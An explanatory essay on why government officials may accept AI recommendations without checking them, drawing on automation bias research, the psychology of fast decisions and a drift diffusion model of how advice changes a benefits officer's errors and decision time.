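# The preference for fast decisions and the use of AI recommendations in government

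## The claim and the terms it uses

Officials increasingly see an AI recommendation when they decide on pensions, housing or unemployment benefits. Here, "recommendation" means any AI output that reaches a person who formally decides, whether it is a risk score, a flag, a proposed decision, a draft or a summary of a file. The official's signature serves as a safeguard against the system's mistakes, but it can work only if the official sometimes disagrees. A popular psychological explanation for why this safeguard fails is that people like to get decisions over with, and the recommendation offers a quick way to do so, so they sign without looking. This explanation combines several claims, which are easier to separate using a worked case.

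### A benefits officer with 40 files

In an invented example, a benefits officer has 40 files to close in a seven-hour day, which leaves ten and a half minutes for each. An AI system has marked every file "pay" or "investigate". Of these marks, 34 are right and six are wrong. The officer follows 36 of them and rejects four.

| Invented example | Officer accepts the mark | Officer overrides the mark | Total |
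|---|---|---|---|
| Mark is right | 32 | 2 (underreliance) | 34 |
| Mark is wrong | 4 (overreliance) | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 36 | 4 | 40 |

An override is a final decision that differs from the recommendation. Overreliance means accepting a wrong recommendation, and researchers usually report it as the share of wrong recommendations that people accept. The officer accepts four out of six, or 67%. Underreliance means rejecting a correct recommendation, which the officer does in two out of 34 cases, or about 6%. The officer ends the day with 34 correct decisions, as many as the system would have reached alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these behaviours, uses the same definitions of overreliance and underreliance.

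A manager who saw only the 90% agreement rate could not tell whether the officer was accepting the marks without checking them. One colleague could agree with 36 of the 40 marks, accept all the right ones, reject four of the six wrong ones and finish with 38 correct decisions. Another could also agree with 36, but accept all six wrong marks, reject four right ones and finish with 30. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) gives a starker example. If a system is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time, their final accuracy can lie anywhere between 33.3% and 100%, depending on which recommendations they reject.

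Agreement has another defect as a measure, which is that the officer may simply have thought the same thing. Suppose she works advice second, meaning that she notes her own answer before the mark appears. On 31 files her note matches the mark, and on three of those both are wrong. Nobody can say whether the mark influenced her on any of the 31. All the information about reliance sits in the other nine files. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) builds this into its definition, where the reliance level is the probability that the final choice matches the AI's answer, given that the AI's answer and the human's differ:

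$$\gamma = \Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}]$$

Suppose the officer switches to the mark on five of the nine files, correcting her answer four times and making it wrong once. She keeps her own answer on the other four and is right on two of them. Her reliance level is five out of nine, or 56%. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also uses a stricter definition of overreliance, which counts only cases where the person started with the right answer and abandoned it for wrong advice. The officer did this once in three opportunities. The same day's work therefore gives an agreement rate of 90% and an overreliance rate of 67% or 33%, depending on the definition. An office that shows the mark as soon as the file opens has no record of the officer's first answer, so it can calculate only the cruder figures.

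Relying too much on AI is not necessarily a bigger problem than relying on it too little. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of the chances where the AI could have corrected them, while the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. The second figure rose above 10% when two AI systems gave the same wrong answer. Question-answering teams are very different from a benefits office, but the result is a reason not to assume that people err more often in one direction than the other.

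### Five links

The popular account is meant to explain why the four wrong marks got through. It makes five linked claims, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

1. People prefer to decide fast. The officer wants the file closed even when she has time to spare. If officers with a free afternoon spent it reading, this link would be in trouble.
2. Deciding fast reduces the use of evidence. She reads the application form and leaves the bank statements. An experienced officer who knows which page matters might lose very little this way.
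3. The recommendation fills the gap. With the statements unread, the mark settles the file. She could instead fall back on a hunch, or on a rule of thumb such as paying when in doubt, and ignore the system altogether.
4. The office rewards this. Targets count closed files and no one asks about unread pages. An office that audited a sample of accepted marks would pull the other way.
5. Errors therefore pass. Wrong marks turn into wrong decisions that a slower officer would have stopped.

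The last link can't be taken for granted. In the invented example, the officer accepted four wrong marks, but she had already reached the same wrong answer by herself on three of them, so the recommendation caused only one of her errors.

Evidence for one link also gives little support to the links next to it. An experiment showing that people dislike waiting does not show that they read fewer pages, and a survey of office targets cannot show that anyone accepted a wrong mark because of those targets. The first link may not even be necessary. A caseload that allows ten and a half minutes a file might produce all the later links in an officer who would love to read every page, and advice to be more patient would not help her.

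### Automation bias

Researchers study the third link as automation bias. The term means following an automated recommendation against other available evidence, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. It comes from aviation research in the 1990s. The aviation industry had automated cockpits to reduce human error, and psychologists working with NASA, including Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, studied the new errors that came with automation.

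They sorted these errors into two kinds. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. The officer opens an investigation because of the mark, although a payslip in the file explains the odd figure. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because no warning came. The officer pays a claim that lists two conflicting addresses, because the system raised no flag.

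An experiment reported to NASA in Skitka's *Automation* shows that such errors can be common even when overall results are better. Eighty students flew simulated flights containing 100 events that required a response. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do, but it failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that their gauges were always accurate. On average, those with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Yet they handled 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.68 for the unaided group. An agency that looked only at the errors its new system had introduced would miss this kind of overall improvement.

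The students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was right 94% of the time, so blind faith does not explain the result very well. Skitka therefore tried to find out whether people look at the other evidence and dismiss it, or never look. Seventy other students read about an aircraft whose computer and gauges gave conflicting information about which engine to shut down, and learned how reliable each source was. They showed no overall preference for the computer and mostly chose whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had probably not looked at the other evidence. This inference is indirect, because the students who read the scenarios did not also have to keep an aircraft on course. But it suggests that the result depends mainly on checking, meaning the time a person spends testing a recommendation against evidence before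 accepting it.

Attention also matters in research on automation complacency. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, treats complacency and automation bias as one thing for convenience. The contributing factors it takes from earlier reviews include workload, time pressure and the difficulty of verifying the output. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes automation bias to users, technical design and organisations. A personal preference for quick decisions is at most one contributing factor.

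### Fast thinking and wrong thinking

The second link seems plausible because of dual-process theory, which holds that people think in two ways, one quick and intuitive, the other slow and deliberate. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) defends a version in which intuitive processes run automatically and supply a default answer, which stands unless deliberate reasoning intervenes. Deliberate reasoning uses working memory, the limited capacity to hold and manipulate information, and lets people think through hypothetical cases. Intuition is usually fast, but speed does not define it, and the paper calls it a fallacy to think that bias always comes from intuition or that deliberation always produces the right answer. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) goes further. It reports that when experiments ask for a hurried answer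 and then a considered one, people whose final answer is right often had it right the first time. It also cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll, in which restricting deliberation on a range of classic reasoning problems lowered accuracy moderately, from 62% to 52%.

Some quick judgments are better than slow ones. *Beyond the Surface*, an article on dual-system theories, describes work by Glöckner in which most people combined several pieces of information in under three seconds and weighted each appropriately. The quality of a judgment depends on how well the way of thinking fits the task. *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) ties the quality of professionals' intuitive judgments to how predictable their environment is and whether they have had the chance to learn its regularities. A benefits officer may have closed thousands of claims, but if she never hears which ones later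 turned out to be false, she has had little chance to learn those regularities.

### Three reasons for a one-minute decision

Suppose the officer accepts a "pay" mark after one minute. She could have at least three quite different reasons, and the computer log would look the same whichever she had.

An official may have a speed preference, meaning that she wants to decide soon even when no deadline requires it. (Psychologists also study need for closure, the desire for a definite answer and an end to uncertainty.) She may be under time pressure, an external limit such as a deadline, a timer or a caseload. Or she may have good grounds for thinking that the time a check would take is better spent on another file.

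Not checking can be easier to defend than it sounds. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) separates two ways of grading reliance. Outcome grading depends on whether the recommendation was correct, and strategy grading on whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person. Working alone, the officer would have got 31 of the 40 files right and the system 34. If she deferred to it on every file, she would accept all six wrong marks, which outcome grading would count as total overreliance, but she would have chosen sensibly by strategy grading. This defence rests on averages, so once she has noticed a payslip that contradicts the mark, the system's record on other people's files is a poor reason to ignore it.

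Much of what people attribute to impatience may have causes other than a wish to be quick. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, repeats a warning that people may "rubber stamp" a decision an algorithm has prepared because they lack the time, context or skills to judge the case. It adds that they may follow the computer to reduce their own responsibility.

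One way to tell the explanations apart is to lift the deadline. If the officer slows down and reads, time pressure was much of the reason she skimmed. If she carries on at a minute a file, what she skims helps show why. An officer with good reason not to check will skim only the kinds of claim on which the system has a strong record, while one who mainly wants to be finished will skim them all. The test is rough, since most people at the end of a long list of files probably have more than one motive.

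### Which public decisions

The most familiar use of AI recommendations in government is in decisions about individual cases. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives eligibility for pension payments, housing assistance and unemployment benefits as examples. The recommendation is typically a score, a flag or a proposed decision. The cases resemble one another, and an appeal or an audit can often establish later what the right answer was. Filling in the four cells of the table above requires some such way to establish the right answer.

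Officials who draft rules and policy may receive a different kind of AI output, such as a summary of consultation responses or a first draft of a regulation. There is rarely a single correct version to check it against. Omissions are hard to spot. For example, an official would have to go back to the original responses to notice that a summary had left out an objection.

In security decisions, from policing to military defence, an AI output may be an alert, a threat assessment or a prediction of where crime will occur. Some of these decisions have to be made quickly, because an attack or emergency limits the time available and waiting can cause harm. An officer who acts on an alert within seconds may have no preference for speed, so how fast people decide in these situations is weak evidence of how fast they would like to decide.

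## Why people prefer to decide quickly

The best evidence that people prefer speed comes from situations in which nobody has to hurry. Psychologists have studied several of these situations, but their experiments measured different things, from the wish for a definite answer to the order in which people do their chores. Popular accounts tend to treat the results as evidence of a general human impatience, though only some of them are relevant to how long an official spends on a file.

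### Wanting an answer

*Motivated closing of the mind* (Kruglanski and Webster, 1996) describes the need for closure, the desire for a definite answer, as nonspecific, meaning that any firm answer will satisfy it. This need produces an urgency tendency, the inclination to reach an answer as soon as possible, and a permanence tendency, the inclination to keep it. Kruglanski and Webster call the resulting behaviour "seizing" and "freezing". People seize on early information that could settle the question. Once they have formed a belief, they freeze on it and give less weight to later information.

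If the benefits officer from the invented example badly wants closure and sees the mark "investigate" when she opens a file, she seizes on it. If she forms her own answer before seeing the mark, she may already have frozen on that answer and be hard to persuade. A strong need for closure could therefore lead to overreliance or underreliance, depending on what she sees first. Kruglanski, Webster and Klem found a similar pattern in 1993, when they had people discuss a legal case, some of them within earshot of a noisy printer. The noise made participants who already had an opinion harder to persuade, and those without one easier to persuade.

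Noise raises the need for closure because it makes thinking harder, so people are more eager to stop. Fatigue has a similar effect. Having to justify a judgment to someone else reduces the need for closure, because a wrong answer then has worse consequences.

Deadlines also raise the need for closure, which makes a preference for speed harder to distinguish from time pressure. A deadline limits the officer's time for a file, and it may also make her want to finish well before the time runs out. If her manager lifts the deadline and she slows down, part of the change may come from a weaker wish to finish. But time pressure doesn't always make people take the first acceptable option. LSE's *Shoppers under pressure shun time limited offers* describes an experiment with price offers that expire. Accepting one ends the search and spares the shopper the regret of learning later that the rejected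 price was the best. Yet, as the title indicates, shoppers short of time tended to avoid these offers.

Need for closure also varies from person to person. Webster and Kruglanski (1994), in *Individual differences in need for cognitive closure*, introduced a questionnaire that covers five aspects of it: how much people want predictability, how much they like order, how uncomfortable ambiguity makes them, how decisive they are and how closed they are to other views. They tested it partly by comparing groups they expected to differ. Only decisiveness is plainly about speed, which makes the questionnaire harder to use in studying fast decisions. An officer who likes order and dislikes surprises could score high and still spend all afternoon on one claim. Neuberg and colleagues criticised the questionnaire in 1997, partly because it seemed to measure more than one thing, and Kruglanski and colleagues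 published a rebuttal the same year.

*When the Need for Closure Promotes Complex Cognition* argues that the need for closure can sometimes lead to more elaborate thought, so a high score need not mean shallow thinking. This makes sense if a person wants an answer that will last, because an unreliable one leaves her with the same uncertainty the next day. The questionnaire alone cannot show whether high scorers adopt AI answers more readily.

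### Doing the urgent thing first

The mere urgency effect is a tendency to choose a task with a short deadline over one that pays more, even when the deadline is not a good reason to choose it. In *The Mere Urgency Effect*, Zhu, Yang and Hsee (2018) tried to rule out sensible reasons for this choice. For instance, the better-paid task may be harder, the urgent one may pay sooner or more certainly, or a person may plan to do both and start with the one that expires.

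In one experiment, described in the Maine newspaper the Press Herald, participants chose between two product-review writing tasks, one paying three Hershey's Kisses and the other five. Without deadlines, almost everyone chose the task that paid five. The researchers told another group that one task had to be done within ten minutes and the other within 24 hours. The ten-minute task always paid three. In this group, 31% chose the lower-paid task, while more than two-thirds still chose the better-paid one. *Mere Urgency Effect*, from the marketing newsletter Why We Buy, is a weaker source and puts the share choosing the lower-paid task without deadlines at 13.3%. If that is right, the short deadline changed the choices of about 18 in every 100 people.

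*People tend to choose impractical and ineffective approaches to tasks and deadlines* (Ercolano, 2018) reports that the effect appears even when the task takes less time than the deadline allows, so the ten-minute limit was not time pressure in the usual sense. Zhu proposes that a limited window draws attention to time and away from the reward. Two results from the five experiments fit this explanation. The effect was stronger in people who thought of themselves as generally busy, and it shrank when the researchers reminded participants of the payoffs at the moment of choice.

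A later study did not find the effect in a more complicated setting. In *Navigating the Balance Between Urgency and Importance*, Wu (2024) had people play a game in which they ordered tasks with different deadlines and point values, and paid them according to their points. Across two experiments, the players gave too much weight to points and too little to deadlines. In the second, which had nearly 500 participants, their order had a correlation of only 0.09 with a strict deadline-first order when all tasks were the same length, and about zero when lengths varied. Players whose order was closer to deadline-first earned more, with a correlation of 0.50. This illustrates that doing the urgent task first is often right, although Wu warns that the game's deadlines happened to favour that strategy.

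Wu's study differs from the original in ways that could explain the result. Zhu and colleagues offered a single choice with little at stake, such as 12 cents versus 16. Wu gave players many tasks, worth roughly 50 to 450 points each, and told them to earn as many points as possible. This instruction may have worked like the payoff reminders that weakened the effect in the original experiments. Benefits officers also have a long list of tasks, but they rarely see a number beside each file showing how much it matters.

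The mere urgency effect, where it is real, concerns which task people pick, and we can infer little from it about how long they spend on that task. The officer might open a simple claim that expires at noon before a suspicious one with no deadline, and still read the simple claim carefully. Any loss of checking would come later, when the officer has only the rest of the afternoon for the suspicious claim. Managers can also create urgency deliberately. Government Executive (2018), a magazine for US federal managers, reports Zhu's suggestion that they keep a team motivated by splitting large projects into smaller tasks with urgent deadlines.

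### Finishing early

An experiment with buckets provides better evidence of a speed preference in the strict sense. Rosenbaum, Gong and Potts (2014), in *Pre-Crastination*, asked students to walk down an alley, pick up one of two buckets and carry it to the end, doing whatever was easier. One bucket stood nearer the start, so choosing it meant carrying it further. The first group had 27 students, and the buckets were full of pennies (Government Executive, 2014). Most students chose the near bucket, and the preference held up across nine experiments with more than 250 participants. Rosenbaum and colleagues coined the term precrastination for hastening a subgoal even when this takes extra physical effort.

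Students said that they wanted to get the task done more quickly. But picking up the near bucket saved no time, as Angleton, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pre-crastination and path planning* when reviewing the later research. It only let the students finish the first step, getting the bucket in hand, sooner, which seems to have made them feel closer to the end. Simple impulsiveness does not explain the preference well, because the preference persisted when participants had to wait up to four seconds at the start line while watching the far end of the alley, and people who scored high on impulsiveness were no more likely to precrastinate.

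Angleton and colleagues consider memory the most promising explanation. People have to keep an unfinished step in mind, and completing it frees that space. If so, people with more to remember should precrastinate more, and several experiments have found that they do. In *Precrastination and Time Perspective*, a 2023 study, 76.5% of participants took the nearer bucket at least once when they had no additional mental task, compared with 91.4% when they had one. Fewer people will have taken it every time, but the increase is in the expected direction. Richter (2015), in a commentary also called *Pre-crastination*, questioned whether the phenomenon was new or "old wine in new skins". That dispute is about the name and the theory, and several laboratories have found the same result for the choice of bucket.

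Angleton and colleagues also describe an experiment that resembles a decision about a pension more closely than carrying a bucket does. People made a yes-or-no judgment twice and were told that only the accuracy of the second answer counted. They could have answered quickly the first time and thought about the second answer, but they took much longer over the first, and their second answer almost always matched it. They evidently settled the question at the first opportunity, although they got no reward for doing so.

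The participants decided early by doing their thinking early, so this result counts against treating precrastination as a cause of careless work. Angleton and colleagues found something similar when 40 students had to click on six numbers in order as fast as they could, after a preview that left one number out. When the missing number was the first, the first click took 1.23 seconds on average. When it came later, the first click still took 0.79 seconds, compared with 0.67 for the other clicks, apparently because students prepared the whole sequence before starting. Angleton and colleagues call this preparation cognitive frontloading.

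An officer who wants to be done with a file might read it immediately and thoroughly. An AI recommendation may change this by letting her clear the file without reading it, but the bucket and number experiments didn't give people such an option. The experiments do suggest that the wish to finish will be strongest in an officer who is keeping track of many unfinished claims.

*Workplace precrastination*, a 2025 paper, develops a questionnaire to measure this tendency in offices. It treats rapid progress, which means trying to carry out a task quickly after starting it, as a separate component. An official can also start early and then work slowly, so a measure that combined early starts with rapid progress would be of little use for studying how officials check AI recommendations.

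### Preferring to act

A goalkeeper facing a penalty can jump left, jump right or stay in the centre. *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers* (Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues, 2007) examines 286 penalty kicks from top leagues and championships and concludes that goalkeepers jump too often. It calls this action bias, a preference for acting when doing nothing would work better.

| Goalkeeper's choice | Kicks | Saves | Save rate |
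|---|---|---|---|
| Jump left | 141 | 20 | 14.2% |
| Stay in the centre | 18 | 6 | 33.3% |
| Jump right | 127 | 16 | 12.6% |

Bar-Eli and colleagues explain this with norm theory, which holds that a bad outcome feels worse when people can easily imagine having avoided it. Goalkeepers normally jump, so conceding a goal while standing still feels like a failure to try. In a survey of 32 top goalkeepers, 15 said their position would affect how bad they felt about conceding. According to The Psychologist, 11 of those 15 would feel worse after staying in the centre.

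The 33.3% save rate for goalkeepers who stayed put is uncertain because it rests on only 18 kicks. Ten of these (56%) happened to go to the centre, compared with 29% of all kicks. If kickers kept their usual aim and goalkeepers who stayed put stopped 60% of central kicks, as in this sample, their save rate would be about 17%, compared with 13% for those who jumped. The advantage of staying would then be much smaller, and a couple of lucky saves could account for it.

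*Should I stay or should I go?* (2009) rejects this conclusion altogether, arguing that Bar-Eli and colleagues treated the kicker's aim as fixed. If goalkeepers often stayed in the centre, kickers would notice and shoot at the sides, and staying would stop working. The paper accounts for this response in a game-theoretic analysis, using the earlier data and 1,043 penalties from the German Bundesliga. It finds that goalkeepers behave close to optimally, which would make jumping a sound rule of thumb.

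The study is poor evidence that people prefer to decide quickly, whoever is right about football. The ball reaches the goal in 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, so whether the goalkeeper jumps or stays, he has to choose at about the same time as the kicker and cannot take longer. Action bias leads to fast decisions only where deciding counts as acting and gathering more evidence counts as doing nothing.

In public policy, a quick decision is often a decision to act. In *Action Bias and Environmental Decisions* (2000), Patt and Zeckhauser used surveys about hypothetical choices to study the bias toward action in environmental policy. They accept that people usually have good reasons to act, and argue that the bias lies in acting out of habit when those reasons are absent. A minister who announces a measure after a chemical spill has visibly acted, while one who orders another month of sampling may seem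 to have done nothing, even if the sampling would show that the measure is useless. Surveys about hypothetical choices cannot show how often this bias affects ministers' decisions.

### How observers judge speed

Besides wanting to be finished, people may decide quickly because of how others will judge them. *Decision time as information in judgment and choice* (Van de Calseyde, Keren and Zeelenberg, 2014) found that observers treat a long decision time as a sign of doubt. A senior official who wants to appear sure of a policy therefore has some reason to decide quickly, even if she would privately like another week.

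Observers don't always approve of quick decisions. In *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character* (2013), Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro told participants about two men who each found a wallet full of cash. One decided immediately what to do and the other thought it over. Participants thought better of the quick man when both returned the money, and worse of him when both kept it. They took his speed to mean that he had no reservations.

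For an elected official, this means that a quick decision should please its supporters and anger its opponents more than a slow one would. A politician who answers mainly to her own side would gain from deciding quickly. One who needs the consent of people who will lose from the decision, such as residents near a planned prison, may do better to show that she hesitated.

*Thought Calibration* (Kupor, Tormala and colleagues, 2014) found that observers reacted better to people who thought longer about a difficult choice, but worse to people who thought longer about an easy one. The experiments did not test AI recommendations, but these could make a choice seem easier. If colleagues believe that a system has already done the hard part, they may see the remaining decision as easy, and an official who spends an hour on it may look indecisive.

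People can also misjudge how quickly others want something done. Giurge's *The Email Urgency Bias* reports eight preregistered experiments, with 4,004 participants in total, in which people who received non-urgent work emails outside working hours overestimated how quickly the senders expected a reply. Deciding a claim is a different task from answering an email, but an officer may similarly hurry to satisfy a manager who would have been happy to wait and could easily have said so.

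### When people delay

There is good evidence that people often put decisions off, particularly important ones. Krijnen, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2015), in *Decision importance as a cue for deferral*, asked 200 people to imagine a letter from their employer about retirement plans. They could join a plan that seemed to suit them or look for more information and decide later. When the decision would affect 80% of their retirement income, 87% deferred it, compared with 69% when it would affect 3%.

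People have good reason to look for more information when more is at stake, so Krijnen and colleagues ran further experiments that removed the benefits of waiting. In one, participants could switch plans or quit at any time, so joining immediately did not limit their options, but 79.3% still deferred the important decision, compared with 65.1% for the unimportant one. In another, importance increased deferral even though waiting cost money and could not produce new information. Krijnen and colleagues conclude that people use importance itself as a cue that a decision should take time.

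The overall rates probably exaggerate how often people delay, because every participant had an explicit "decide later" option and most of the choices were imaginary. The difference between important and unimportant decisions is more informative, and it disappeared only when one option was clearly better than the others. An AI recommendation might make an option look clearly better and so remove a reason for the officer to pause. Nobody in these experiments received a recommendation, so this is only a conjecture.

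People can also spend too long on decisions that hardly matter. When two options are nearly equal in value, choosing between them is difficult, but the loss from picking the worse one is small. Someone with limited time should settle such choices quickly and save the time for choices where the options differ more. *Irrational time allocation in decision-making* (Oud et al., 2016) reports experiments in which participants spent too much time on the close choices and did better when the researchers imposed a time limit. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people generally decide too fast.

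A distant deadline can encourage delay. In *The Mere Deadline Effect*, Zhu and colleagues (2019) found that people judge a goal to be harder when they have longer to reach it, even if the deadline is unrelated to the goal's difficulty. Ercolano adds that they may then procrastinate or give up. The effect was weaker for well-defined tasks and for people with experience of the work, so it should affect a benefits officer less than an official given six months to draft a new regulation.

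People also show omission bias, a preference for not acting. Bar-Eli and colleagues recount a classic demonstration by Kahneman and Tversky, in which Paul considers switching his shares to another company but keeps them and misses out on $1,200. George switches and ends up $1,200 worse off than if he had kept his original shares. A large majority of participants thought that George, who acted, would feel more regret. Norm theory predicts that people will lean towards whatever is normal in their situation, which accounts for both this result and the jumping goalkeepers. *Revisiting status quo bias*, a preregistered replication with two samples of just over 300 people each, found strong support in three of four scenarios for a related preference for sticking with an option already chosen.

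Fear of blame can slow public officials down. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), the political scientist Kent Weaver argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. Politicians with that motive have reason to postpone decisions that will leave some people worse off. A caseworker may likewise ask for one more document because she fears having to defend a refusal. But an AI recommendation could reverse the effect. A Council of Europe study by Zuiderveen Borgesius noted that people may follow a computer to reduce their own responsibility. The same caseworker could then close the case quickly because she could put some of the blame on the system.

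### When to expect a speed preference

People are most likely to prefer fast decisions in work where open cases are a burden and closing them is normal, such as processing routine benefit claims. The officer has many claims in mind at once, each matters little to her personally, and she rarely has to explain her decisions. Noise and tiredness should strengthen the wish to finish, so the preference should be easier to detect in the last files of the afternoon than in the first.

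Officials are less likely to prefer a fast decision when they regard it as important, cannot easily reverse it, or may be held responsible for it. Removing a child from a family or cancelling a large contract would usually meet these conditions. In such cases delay may be the bigger problem for an agency, and a rule that forces everyone to slow down could make it worse. People may also already spend too long choosing between similar options, such as two nearly equal bids for a cleaning contract.

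The same official can move between the two groups within a day, depending on how important each case seems to her. A housing claim that is an officer's thirtieth of the day may decide whether the applicant has somewhere to live. The experiments on importance varied the stakes for the person deciding, whereas a benefits officer decides mostly about other people's money and homes. She may therefore feel little of the pull towards delay that Krijnen and colleagues measured, even when delay would help.

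## How deciding quickly changes the use of evidence

An officer may stop reading sooner because she wants to finish or because her manager wants her to. With skill and evidence fixed, quicker decisions contain more errors, a rule called the speed-accuracy trade-off. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026), in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*, attribute this to noise. Some of what a person sees or remembers will mislead her, but the misleading parts tend to cancel out as she takes in more information.

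The benefit of extra time usually shrinks as a decision takes longer. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an earlier experiment in which people saw two faces for a fifth of a second and judged correctly about 60% of the time whether they matched. With two seconds, they were right nearly 90% of the time, about as often as with no limit. But in another study, both novices and professional examiners performed better with 30 seconds than with two.

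### The drift diffusion model

Psychologists often describe the trade-off between speed and accuracy with the drift diffusion model, which covers choices between two answers. The model grew out of a statistical test from the Second World War, in which an inspector keeps taking observations until they favour one hypothesis strongly enough.

Suppose the right decision on a claim is to pay it. The officer starts at zero, with no view either way. What she reads moves her up, towards the right answer, or down, towards the wrong one. On average she moves up at a rate v, called the drift, which is higher when the file is clear or the officer is skilled. Random noise of size s pushes her off this average path. She pays the claim if she reaches +a, and wrongly refuses it if she reaches −a. The threshold a is therefore the amount of evidence she requires. In symbols, her position x changes by

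$$dx = v\,dt + s\,dW, \qquad x(0)=0,$$

where dW is the random part. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give the two results that matter here:

$$\Pr(\text{error}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{2va/s^2}}, \qquad \text{mean decision time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh\!\left(\frac{va}{s^2}\right)$$

The function tanh rises from zero towards one as the quantity in brackets grows.

If v and s are both 1 and one unit of time is ten minutes, a careful officer with a threshold of 1 gets 12% of files wrong and takes 7.6 minutes per file on average. If she halves her threshold to 0.5, she gets 27% wrong and takes an average of 2.3 minutes. With a threshold of 2, she would get only about 2% wrong but take an average of 19 minutes.

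A low threshold for deciding can have several causes. According to *Fast and slow errors*, the common interpretation of experiments in which people are told to hurry is that they decide when they are less certain. An officer with a strong preference for speed would do the same without being told to, so her threshold shows how much evidence she wants before deciding, but not why.

A timer on each file works differently because it stops the officer whether or not she has reached her threshold. If a timer cut her off at 2.3 minutes and she gave whichever answer the evidence favored so far, she would get 32% of files wrong, compared with 27% when she stops at her own threshold and averages the same time. At 7.6 minutes, the figures are 19% and 12%. With a threshold, she can finish early when the first few pages agree and keep reading when they conflict. A caseload that limits only her total time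 still lets her do this, so it should reduce her accuracy less than a timer that allows the same average time per file.

Bogacz and colleagues find that the best threshold depends on what the person is trying to achieve. Suppose each file requires 14 minutes of paperwork besides the decision. With the lower threshold, the officer makes about 2.7 correct decisions an hour, and with the higher one about 2.4. If only correct decisions count, the lower threshold is better. But it also leads her to make about one wrong decision an hour instead of one every three hours, and the extra correct decisions hardly compensate a claimant who loses a benefit by mistake. In the model, the best threshold rises as the penalty for errors increases.

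The best threshold also depends on the file. If the file contains no useful information, the officer should guess at once, since reading will not help. If the evidence is overwhelming, she can also decide almost immediately. Long reading is useful for files between these extremes.

### Adding a recommendation

The simplest way to include a recommendation is to move the officer's starting point. If she sees the mark before she opens the file, she begins some distance towards the answer it favours. Call this distance the lean. Her starting point z is positive when the advice is right and negative when it is wrong, and her chance of a correct decision becomes

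$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \frac{1-e^{-2v(a+z)/s^2}}{1-e^{-4va/s^2}}$$

If P is this probability, her average time is (a(2P − 1) − z)/v. The table uses a lean of 0.3 and keeps v and s at 1. Its last three rows mix right and wrong advice in the proportions shown.

| Situation | Careful officer (a = 1): errors | Careful officer: average time | Hurried officer (a = 0.5): errors | Hurried officer: average time |
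|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 12% | 7.6 min | 27% | 2.3 min |
| Right advice | 6% | 5.9 min | 8% | 1.2 min |
| Wrong advice | 23% | 8.3 min | 62% | 1.8 min |
| AI right on 55% of files | 14% | 7.0 min | 32% | 1.5 min |
| AI right on 65% of files | 12% | 6.7 min | 27% | 1.4 min |
| AI right on 85% of files | 8% | 6.2 min | 16% | 1.3 min |

Advice, whether right or wrong, has a larger effect on officers who decide quickly. Wrong advice raises the careful officer's error rate by 11 percentage points and the hurried officer's by 35. Right advice lowers those rates by 6 and 19 points respectively. The advice initially pushes both officers equally toward a decision, but that push is 30% of what the careful officer needs to decide and 60% of what the hurried officer needs. The hurried officer therefore sees much less evidence that could change her mind.

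Wrong advice slows careful officers, who usually have to reconsider and reject it, but hurried officers decide faster with wrong advice than with none. An office that measured only speed would therefore see an improvement on the files where hurried officers made the most mistakes.

### How much leaning is too much

At 65%, the table shows the same error rates as with no advice. For any lean, accuracy stays unchanged when the AI is right with probability

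$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2v|z|/s^2}}$$

With the values used here, the break-even accuracy p is 64.6%. It is the same for the careful and the hurried officer because the formula does not include the threshold a. Leaning on the AI's advice saves both officers almost a minute a file. It also reduces errors when the AI's accuracy is above p, but adds errors when it is below. Leaning on advice is therefore a mistake only when the lean is larger than the AI's accuracy warrants.

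The formula also matches Bayes' rule, the standard rule for combining a prior probability with new evidence. If the officer knows only that the AI is right 65% of the time, Bayes' rule gives her a starting lean of 0.3 toward its answer. She then reads until she is as sure as she would have been without advice, so her accuracy does not change.

The system in the earlier invented example was right on 34 of 40 files, or 85%, which warrants a lean of 0.87. A careful officer who leaned this far would keep her 12% error rate and cut her average time from 7.6 minutes to about 1.5. She would also accept 76% of the system's wrong marks. She would look like an extreme case by the usual measure of overreliance, although she is using the system as Bayes' rule prescribes and making no more errors than before. With half that lean, she would take 5.4 minutes and get only 8% of files wrong. An office can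 use the AI's accuracy to save time or to prevent errors, and officers who are eager to finish will probably choose to save time.

A lean of 0.87 is already past the hurried officer's threshold of 0.5. When she works alone, she is satisfied with being right 73% of the time. Following the mark without reading anything would make her right 85% of the time, so by her own standard she has no reason to open the file. If this happens in an office, telling officers to trust the system less addresses the wrong problem, because their trust is justified but their standard of evidence is too low.

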